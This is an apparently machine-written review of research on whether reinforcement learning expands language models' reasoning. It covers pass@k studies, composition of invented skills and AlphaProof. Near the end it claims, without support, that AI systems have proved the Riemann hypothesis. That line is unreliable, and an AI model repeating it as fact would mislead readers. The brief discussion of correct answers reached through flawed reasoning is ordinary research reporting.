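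Sampling can show that a solution lies above such a threshold, since one sound solution is enough, but it can't show that a solution is out of reach. If 256 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and after 1,024 failures it could still be as high as 0.3%. The same uncertainty applies to the trained model, so it may still be able to solve some of the problems it seems to have lost the ability to solve, only more rarely.

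Low probabilities can also rise with training. Suppose a solution depends on ten independent decisions, each of which the model gets right 10% of the time. The whole solution then appears once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each decision to 90%, it appears about 35% of the time. The base model already had some chance of getting every step right, but for practical purposes the trained model has gained an ability. Whether training combines known skills in this way has to be tested, and experiments with artificial tasks can test it more directly than pass@k on competition problems.

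### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it counts answers that are correct by luck. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. If $D$ of $n$ attempts qualify, the estimate for a problem is $1-\binom{n-D}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

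There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each one several times. They reported results under three rules, in which a solution had to pass at least one check, a majority of them, or all of them. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised their solutions. The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, and there was none on Minerva, perhaps because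 DAPO trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

How could a reward for the final answer improve the reasoning? Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does, and $q$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage of a sound attempt is

$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

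where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha > \beta$, and the average for faulty attempts, $-q(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, is then negative. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average without ever checking it. The formula gives no guarantee for new problems, and it allows a particular bad habit to survive if it often leads to the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But a substantial fraction of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning after the model was getting nearly every easy training problem right.

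The objection explains part of the catching up on the AIME, but probably not all of it. When Yue and colleagues removed every AIME problem that their 7-billion-parameter model could occasionally answer without reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 problems followed the same trend. The curves also crossed in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. But the programming evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained with reinforcement learning, which kept its lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. The judge is also a weak point because it was trained on the output of a later version of DeepSeek-R1, so its verdicts may be biased toward solutions written in the style that reinforcement learning produces. However, manual checks on some of the hardest problems supported those verdicts.

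### Longer training and targeted practice

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for longer and on more kinds of task, and reported new reasoning patterns and a wider reasoning boundary. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and Diao's team suspected that earlier studies had missed this because they trained in one domain and stopped before real exploration began. The team also acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

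The length of training alone can't explain the difference, because longer training made coverage worse in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. The variety of problems is a more plausible explanation. A model that revisits the same 2,000 problems can raise its reward by narrowing to whatever methods work on them, which is harder with a broad and changing set. This is one reason to be careful about applying the narrowing result to leading developers, who can train on many more problems.

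Another approach helps the model with problems where every rollout fails, which leave GRPO nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first use 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They pick 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that are just beyond its ability, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to those 20. Then they run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems around that limit, and repeat the whole cycle twice.

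Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Summed over the five models, the starting versions failed to solve 538 test problems. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before.

Because training included the teacher's solutions, this result reflects both imitation and reinforcement learning. The solutions may also have an effect out of proportion to their number, because adding one good demonstration to a group of failed attempts can provide a success to reinforce.

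The baseline is a second problem. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems in 256 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured 20.8% for the base version of that model in a single attempt. Something in Cai and colleagues' set-up, perhaps the prompt or the length limit, seems to have lowered the starting model's score. If so, the starting model could probably already solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

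### Agents that search for information

Extra attempts can't always replace extra steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model that doesn't already know must look up who directed the film, then look up that person. A model allowed only one search can succeed only by guessing, however many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to $T$ rounds of interaction with a tool.

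They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool on 200 questions, once with GRPO and once by supervised fine-tuning on expert search sequences for the same questions. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The table gives the number of problems out of 100 that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches where search was available:

| Type of problem | Before training | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Gained / lost through reinforcement learning |
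|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On the questions with dependent searches, the pattern was the reverse of that in mathematics. The original model did slightly better on the first attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%, but the trained model did better when each was allowed about four or more attempts. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training expanded the model's capabilities.

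Five gains and one loss are weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, and even in mathematics, where the models had no training, three problems were gained and three lost. The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger evidence. On the same 100 questions, nine were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning, a split that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned model also varied its searches less, averaging 15 different sequences of queries in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of a model's searches, though imitating a small set of experts can.

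Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the earlier model could not solve in any number of attempts, and 64 attempts cannot establish that. By their own account, training shifts probability towards strategies that the original model already used. Neither model gained much from a third search, so training hadn't taught longer chains of searching. The trained agent solves a few more questions within a fixed budget. This is encouraging for tool use, but the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model searching ten paragraphs, and agents that work for hours on the open web face a very different task.

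### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Researchers can investigate what a base model lacks by giving it parts of the trained model, instead of counting solved problems. Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO, using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They ran both models side by side over the same text. The base model sampled each token unless the two models disagreed on the most likely one, in which case the program inserted the trained model's most likely token. Only about 4% of tokens came from the trained model, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 77% to 109%, but experiments with two other pairs of models on MATH-500 gave similar shares.

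A few borrowed tokens can have this large an effect because the base model continues from each one. Responses nearly doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, although the base model wrote 96% of the text.

The first of those tokens was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word and then letting it write the rest itself raised accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the whole gain. A one-word prompt is hardly a new mathematical ability, so training worked partly by putting the model into a mode of working that it already had.

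The later choices contributed more, adding another 5.2 points after the same opening. This gain depended on the trained model's choice of word in each context, rather than on an obvious trick. Zhang and colleagues looked at successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up under 3%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. Accuracy reached only 14.7% when the base model's own top-ranked token was inserted at the points of disagreement.

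The same study tested the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model, making its likely responses even more likely. Power sampling does this without training. It draws whole responses with probability proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha$, here with $\alpha = 4$, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sampling from that distribution exactly is infeasible, so the program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and keeps or rejects each change.

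On MATH-500, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for reinforcement learning. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on the AIME, where always choosing the most likely token did about as well or better. More of its long responses ended in repetition or without an answer, so a better sampler might improve scores further. Still, the result fits the training rule. Sharpening favours responses to which the model assigns high probability, and on hard problems these are often not the correct responses that a verifier favours.

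Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage. After 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model had again tied, solving 61.6% and 61.4% of the problems. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model narrowly isn't. The combination uses more compute per attempt, since both models run at every step. The result doesn't show that training created solutions unavailable before, but it suggests that pass@k understates what the trained model learned. Some of the trained model's choices are useful on problems that it fails to solve alone. It may fail on them because training also made its responses too alike. Among 16 responses to a problem, it had on average 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

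### Formatting and existing habits

Some of the gain in small models has little to do with mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. The researchers trained a single autoencoder on activations from before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

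Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger marked paragraph breaks, new steps, arithmetic signs and the edges of formulas, and some that weakened tracked the people, objects and units in the problem. Du and colleagues graded answers in two ways to measure the effect on accuracy. Strict grading accepted a correct answer only in the marked form that had earned rewards in training, and lenient grading accepted it in any form.

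| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answer in the marked form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the amplified features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled but lenient accuracy hardly changed, so the model had mostly learned to present answers it could already work out. Adding the amplified features to the untrained model had the same effect. Du and colleagues say this recovers around 80% of the gain, although in this experiment the altered model scored slightly higher than the trained one.

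Another test used 29 grade-school problems that a related base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after training. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. This was an easy test, because about 24% of its individual attempts succeeded.

Two further results show that formatting explains only part of the gain. With 2,000 more steps of training, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the untrained model in that comparison. Putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt, with no training, produced nearly all of the gain on grade-school problems but only about a third of it on MATH-500. Yue and colleagues left such examples out of their prompts, so formatting may also explain part of the large first-attempt gain in their comparisons.

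Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similarly small change in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. Supervised fine-tuning brought many new heads into use for reasoning and kept them, whereas GRPO brought in few, and which ones it used changed as the reward rose and fell. A small internal change can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the borrowed tokens show, so we can't infer from this how much a model has learned.

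If reinforcement learning mostly draws on existing habits, it should work better in models that already have the right ones. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied habits such as checking a result and backtracking from a dead end, which some base models show before any reinforcement learning. When trained on a number puzzle, a Qwen model that showed these habits improved much more than a Llama model of the same size that rarely did. After fine-tuning on examples of these habits, the Llama model improved as well, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

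*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that a Qwen mathematics model improved when trained with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, even random ones. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so training must have made some useful habit from pretraining more frequent. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from such rewards. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from its verifier, unless the experiment includes a comparison with uninformative rewards.

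### From small models to the largest ones

Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which seem to have unusually useful habits for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of training limits most such studies to models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. It is unclear how well the results carry over to the models that leading developers train.

The formatting results are probably the least likely to carry over to leading models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that puts its answer in the required form 9% of the time can easily raise its score by formatting more answers correctly, but a leading model will already have made that gain. The same is probably true of the word "Alright", which Zhang and colleagues connect with earlier work that traces such openings to a model's training data.

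The crossing curves are harder to dismiss, because they appear at every size tested, up to DAPO-32B. But the controlled experiment by Yue and colleagues ran for 450 steps, or about 460,000 attempts, all on the same 2,000 problems, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. A larger base model also solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning should have more successes to amplify, and progress on one problem should more often make the next one solvable.

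One could test this directly by publishing pass@k curves for a leading model before and after reinforcement learning, with someone checking the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI has released both R1-Zero and its base model, so outsiders could try this at that scale, though thousands of long attempts per problem would be expensive. For tasks that take a model hours, even a few hundred attempts may cost too much, so the base model in practice cannot find a solution that it would reach once in 100,000 tries.

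## Combining known skills into new ones

Competition problems are poorly suited to settling this dispute because nobody knows exactly what a base model learned from the web. Researchers can instead invent the skills themselves. They teach a model two made-up operations, f and g, without showing it any worked examples of f(g(x)), and then reward it only for solving combined problems. If the model learns to combine the operations, it has done so without a demonstration, and the researchers know which skills it started with.

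Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 58214 becomes 82145. Operation G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 58214 becomes 88214. Doing F and then G gives

$$58214 \xrightarrow{F} 82145 \xrightarrow{G} 12145,$$

while G and then F gives 82148. To solve such a problem, a model has to hold on to the intermediate string, use it as the next input and keep the operations in order. That is harder than it looks. Qu trained three small models until they performed F and G almost perfectly on their own. None of them solved any of 150 combined problems, with 64 attempts at each.

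### Practice on pairs

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that rearrange, filter or alter strings, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. Its prompts included the definitions while it wrote worked examples, but the researchers deleted the definitions before fine-tuning, so the model had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, they trained the model on one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

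The comparison included rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct attempts and ignores the wrong ones.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

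The model in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If combining functions only meant doing one after another, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs and 73% of the triples. So most of its failures came from combining the functions.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on chains of four from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on chains that long. The model must have been able to solve some pairs beforehand, since GRPO needs some successes to learn from. Training made it reliable on pairs, and longer chains then became easier.

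The accuracy figures alone don't show whether training expanded the model's capabilities. Accuracy on triples started at about 5%, and a model could reach that average by solving every problem once in 20 attempts. But Yuan and colleagues also looked at problems where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero, and the trained model did far better on those. They suggest that Yue and colleagues found base models catching up partly because the test problems were ones base models could already solve, so there was little need for new skills.

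The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. A model that could do the basic Countdown steps scored 35% on three-level Countdown problems, although its training in combining skills had used only strings.

Training directly on Countdown also generalises. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts, it solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and around 40% of those with six. It also learned to produce a family of expressions, A/B + C and its four-number extensions, that the researchers had removed from training. Success depended heavily on the structure of the expression. The researchers suggest this is due to a "lookahead bottleneck", meaning that the model has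 trouble choosing early steps that suit later ones.

The models in these experiments all had ordinary pretraining, which certainly included nested functions in code, so they may already have learned to combine functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty by pretraining a transformer only on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules. With a reward for the final answer alone, the transformer learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved results at first but then stalled, much as it had on the string functions.

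### Questions about invented people

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a more natural combination, in which the model uses remembered facts together with facts in the prompt. They wrote biographies of fictional people, linked by 39 relations such as spouse and business partner. In one question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt gives the editor's name, but the model has to remember who the partner is.

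A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by imitation on about 181,000 such questions scored 90% when the sequence of relations was familiar. It still scored 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, so imitation had taught it a good deal about combining them. Its score fell to 18% on questions with at least one relation that had never appeared in a training question.

Another copy learned the two skills separately, answering some questions from memory and others from the prompt. It scored only 35%, 28% and 24% on the combined questions at the three levels of novelty. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled its scores at every level. Further imitation training on the same questions led to higher scores than reinforcement learning on familiar sequences, but scores less than half as high on the most novel questions.

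The pass@k results are the strongest part of the study. When the model had learned the two skills separately, the lead from reinforcement learning lasted even at 512 attempts. When it had learned from combined questions, the lead disappeared by about 32 attempts, as in the mathematics experiments. Leaving out either of the separate skills also removed most of the benefit. After reinforcement learning, the model's first mistake came on average 71.8% of the way through the chain of facts, up from 18.5% before.

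### Chaining real mathematics problems

Real problems can be combined too. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example made from two problems. The first is to find the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$, which is 7. The second is to simplify an algebraic expression containing the number 1. In the combined problem, X is the first answer, and the 1 is replaced with Y, defined as 6 less than X. Y is therefore 1, so the final answer is the same as the second problem's and the existing answer key still works.

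Chaining problems together was meant to get more use out of those that had become too easy. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 12,000 competition problems, the share it solved on every attempt passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at around 75%. The model no longer learned anything from those problems, but chaining them made many useful again.

Ordinary GRPO gave this model an average of 16.6% on four harder mathematics tests. Training on the same number of chained problems gave 18.8%, and a curriculum that went up to chains of three gave 26.3%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, chained problems raised the average from 25.7% to 30.4%. The largest gain, from 15.5% to 30.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model, is probably misleading. Ordinary training left that model below the 4-billion-parameter one, so the ordinary run may have gone badly.

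These are averages over single attempts, so we can't tell from them whether the models gained new abilities or used existing ones more reliably. But they suggest that combining skills is useful practice outside artificial tasks.

### When reinforcement learning finds nothing to reward

Some failures are consistent with these results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematical skills separately, often to over 69% accuracy, and found that they almost always failed when a problem needed two of them together. The models were never rewarded for combining skills, and Yuan and colleagues also found almost no gain from practice on single functions.

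*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) presents a more direct conflict. Its problems use arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers, and the answer to one part feeds into the next. The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on these longer chains when the demonstrations included chains of two, but brought no improvement when they included only the separate parts.

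Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the string-function results. The results could differ largely because the string model practised on pairs, whereas the arithmetic model without composed demonstrations went straight to chains of three or more. The arithmetic model might have managed pairs if it had practised them first, but the experiment didn't test that.

Reinforcement learning taught the arithmetic models to choose between methods they already knew. Some problems are easier to work forwards and others backwards. A model whose demonstrations used both methods at random improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on longer problems, because it learned which method suited which problem. A model that knew only the forward method improved from 57.0% to 58.3%.

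The negative result that is hardest to dismiss comes from Ma and Anand (*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, 2026). Their models see three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and have to write the program that produced it. The programming language has 119 basic operations. A depth-1 program uses one layer of operations, and a depth-2 program nests one layer inside another.

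Many programs that appear to have depth 2 can be reduced to a single operation. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. A program is structurally irreducible if no shallower program does the same thing. Even then, a simpler program may fit the examples in the prompt. If every grid in the prompt is symmetrical, a mirror operation has no visible effect, so a program without it also fits all three pairs. The examples are observationally irreducible if no simpler program fits them.

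Ma and Anand fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 depth-1 demonstrations and 100 depth-2 ones, then measured pass@64 on new depth-2 tasks. The model solved 18.3% when the demonstrations met both conditions, irreducible programs and carefully chosen grids. It solved 6.9% when the programs were irreducible but the grids were carelessly chosen, and under 1% when the programs were reducible, regardless of the grids. Increasing the number of depth-2 demonstrations that met both conditions from 100 to 250 raised the score to 33.6%.

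In four runs, reinforcement learning from a model that had seen only depth-1 demonstrations never got above 1%. Three of those runs had problems: a learning rate too low to have much effect, forgetting of depth-1 skills, and too strong a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Better evidence comes from sampling the starting model 512 times on each of 500 depth-2 tasks. None of the 256,000 programs was correct, so reinforcement learning would have had no correct programs to reward.

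The model did not know all the parts either, since 35 of the 52 operations in the depth-2 programs never appeared in the depth-1 demonstrations. The model also has to do more in this task than it did with the string functions. There, a prompt like func_2(func_16(x)) gives the functions and their order, so the model only has to carry them out. Here it has to discover which operations to use, and 119 operations make over 14,000 ordered pairs, although the language's type rules exclude many of them.

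### Whole solutions and separate parts

Qu argues that no one can tell whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first measuring what the base model can already do. Qu proposes measuring two things before training starts.

Full-solution support is essentially coverage, measured by pass@k at the largest number of attempts that the researcher can afford. Primitive coverage is about the separate steps. The researcher gives the model the correct intermediate state, names the next operation, and checks whether it can carry that operation out. If $q_j$ is its success rate on step $j$, then primitive coverage for the problem is

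$$\hat{c} = \min_j q_j.$$

A model that performs three necessary steps correctly 99%, 95% and 10% of the time has a primitive coverage of 10%, because an error in the weakest step can make the whole solution wrong.

A model is in the amplification regime when it can do every step and often produces whole solutions. When it can do every step but rarely or never produces a whole solution, it is composition-limited. Reinforcement learning can then teach the combination if the model occasionally succeeds. Otherwise, the model first needs demonstrations, hints or easier combinations. When the model also can't do some of the steps, it is acquisition-limited, and somebody usually has to teach it those steps before rewards can help.

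Qu tested this with the digit strings. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on combined problems before and after the same GRPO training, which rewarded an attempt only if every intermediate string was correct.

| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
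| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Knowing both operations wasn't enough for the two Qwen models. Gemma succeeded, but before reinforcement learning it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes seem to have been enough to get the learning started, though Qu found them only after the result was known.

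The evidence for full-solution support is therefore good, if not very surprising. The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. After 300 combinations, the models that had never practised G on its own could use it inside a longer solution but still failed almost every isolated test of it, so the measure missed a skill they had. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what support already does. Primitive coverage may still affect how easily support can be created. With 100 combinations, the models that knew both operations began to find whole solutions, while those that knew only F found none.

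### Which conflicts remain

This account explains several disagreements. Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on problems that the base model could sometimes solve, where one would expect amplification. The string model could solve some pairs, and practicing on those enabled it to solve longer chains. The grid model with only depth-1 demonstrations lacked many of the parts and never found a whole solution, so its failure is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does when a model sometimes succeeds. The arithmetic model without composed demonstrations probably also found few or no whole solutions, but it knew the parts, so its limit was in combining them.

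The account doesn't explain why reinforcement learning helped the grid model so little after it had seen 100 good depth-2 demonstrations. The model could already solve some depth-2 tasks, about 2% on the first attempt and 20.4% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the 64-attempt rate by 2.1 points, and by 512 attempts there was no detectable difference. Qu's Qwen2.5 model started lower, at 7.3% within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised that to 32.2%. Ma and Anand tried giving partial credit for useful intermediate steps, which changed what the model wrote but didn't detectably improve its results. Performance on depth-3 tasks didn't improve either, although the string and arithmetic models did extend their skills to longer chains.

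Several differences could be responsible. The grid models wrote their programs directly, without reasoning first, and fine-tuning on machine-written explanations made them worse. Ma and Anand favour the explanation that pretraining prepared models for nested functions and arithmetic but not for this obscure grid language. Searching for an unknown program might also be harder to learn than carrying out named steps. No experiment has yet varied these differences one at a time.

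It is also unclear why reinforcement learning beat rejection fine-tuning so heavily on the string functions, since imitation can teach models to combine skills in other settings. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a transformer trained on 30 to 100 combinations with the steps written out handled 3,125 new ones almost perfectly. Rejection fine-tuning never penalises wrong attempts, which may matter when most attempts fail, but Qu's two measures don't address this possibility.

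All of these models are small by current standards. Qu's have under 2 billion parameters, and the largest in the grid experiments has 32 billion. With the same demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller ones, scoring 25.4% against 18.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still solved nothing at depth 2 when it had seen only depth-1 programs.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

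If reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, developers can try to make them possible through earlier training. Mid-training, which comes between general pretraining and reinforcement learning, continues next-token prediction on text chosen for the skills it contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied all three stages together in controlled reasoning tasks. Qu reports that they found reinforcement learning helped most on tasks near the edge of what the model could do, and that using part of a fixed computing budget for mid-training could make the later gains generalise much better. Ma and Anand add that, in the same study, reinforcement learning could carry a skill into a new context only if the model had at least a little exposure to that context in pretraining.

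The grid experiments suggest that, in the extra text, a few examples that really require a combination help more than many that only appear to. Ma and Anand found a weaker version of this effect in ordinary English. They trained models on 500 questions meant to need two passages of text. When the questions really did need both, the model scored 0.791 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.752 when one passage was enough.

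The model with the highest accuracy after supervised fine-tuning can be the wrong one to start reinforcement learning from. Qu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models with better accuracy at that stage sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning, and that pass@k with many attempts was a much better guide. Developers can measure pass@k on real problems if they have a verifier and enough compute for the attempts. Primitive coverage is harder to measure on real problems, because a proof or a large program can usually be built in several ways, each needing different parts.

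## What the AI proofs of open mathematical problems show

Since May 2026, AI systems have found proofs for a long list of open mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Copying existing proofs can't by itself explain these results, because an open problem has no existing proof to copy. The results alone don't show that reinforcement learning made the difference, because that depends on how developers trained the models.

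### AlphaProof

The best-documented case is AlphaProof, a slightly older system from Google DeepMind that attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its training.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is a series of commands, such as splitting a problem into cases or applying a known theorem, and after each command Lean displays what is left to prove. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step and rejects the proof if any step fails. AlphaProof therefore gets no reward for lucky guesses or persuasive but faulty arguments, which training that checks only a final number can reward.

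AlphaProof first learned by imitation. DeepMind pretrained a network of about 3 billion parameters on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on roughly 300,000 proof steps from Lean proofs that people had written. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had put into Lean, so another model translated about a million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations changed the meaning of the original, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice on the altered problems. It searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, and the network trained on those that Lean accepted, so no human had to supply solutions.

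For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training during the test. A language model wrote a very large number of variants of each one, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof ran the same reinforcement learning on them. Some variants were easy enough to solve, so the system had successes to learn from even while every attempt at the original failed.

AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. The comparison with contestants favors AlphaProof, because people first translated the problems into Lean and it took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had nine hours in all.

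Hubert and colleagues also measured how much extra computation per problem helped. On a collection of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved about 33% with two minutes of computation on one specialised chip, and about 44% with 12 hours. Training on variants of each problem, with 500 chip-days per problem, raised the figure to about 58%. That step used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour runs, so the gain can't be attributed to learning alone. Still, AlphaProof is good evidence that reinforcement learning with an exact verifier can teach a model to prove things it has never seen anyone prove, although the people who set these problems already had solutions.

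### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, writing its proofs in English. In the announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Alexander Wei (not the Wei who proposed the verifier's law) said that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Wei credited the result to both "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and "test-time compute scaling", which means letting the model do more computation on each problem.

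Other statements from OpenAI suggest that the training was broad. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that the model had received very little work specific to the Olympiad, according to The Decoder (2025), and that the same reinforcement learning system had produced the company's new general agent and its entry in a programming contest. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team applied reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to verify and did not rely on formal checkers such as Lean. This matters because most other fields have nothing like Lean. But OpenAI didn't publish the method, so outsiders can't tell how well it would work in those fields. The Decoder reported complaints at the time that the company had disclosed little about the model's architecture, training data or costs.

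Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also solved five of the six problems, again in ordinary language. The system combined almost every feature that could plausibly explain its success. DeepMind's announcement mentions new reinforcement learning techniques that used data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also mentions a curated collection of good solutions, general hints about Olympiad problems in the model's instructions, and a mode that explores several lines of thought in parallel.

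The developers know how they trained their models, so their statements deserve some weight, but neither company published results for the same model without reinforcement learning.

### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

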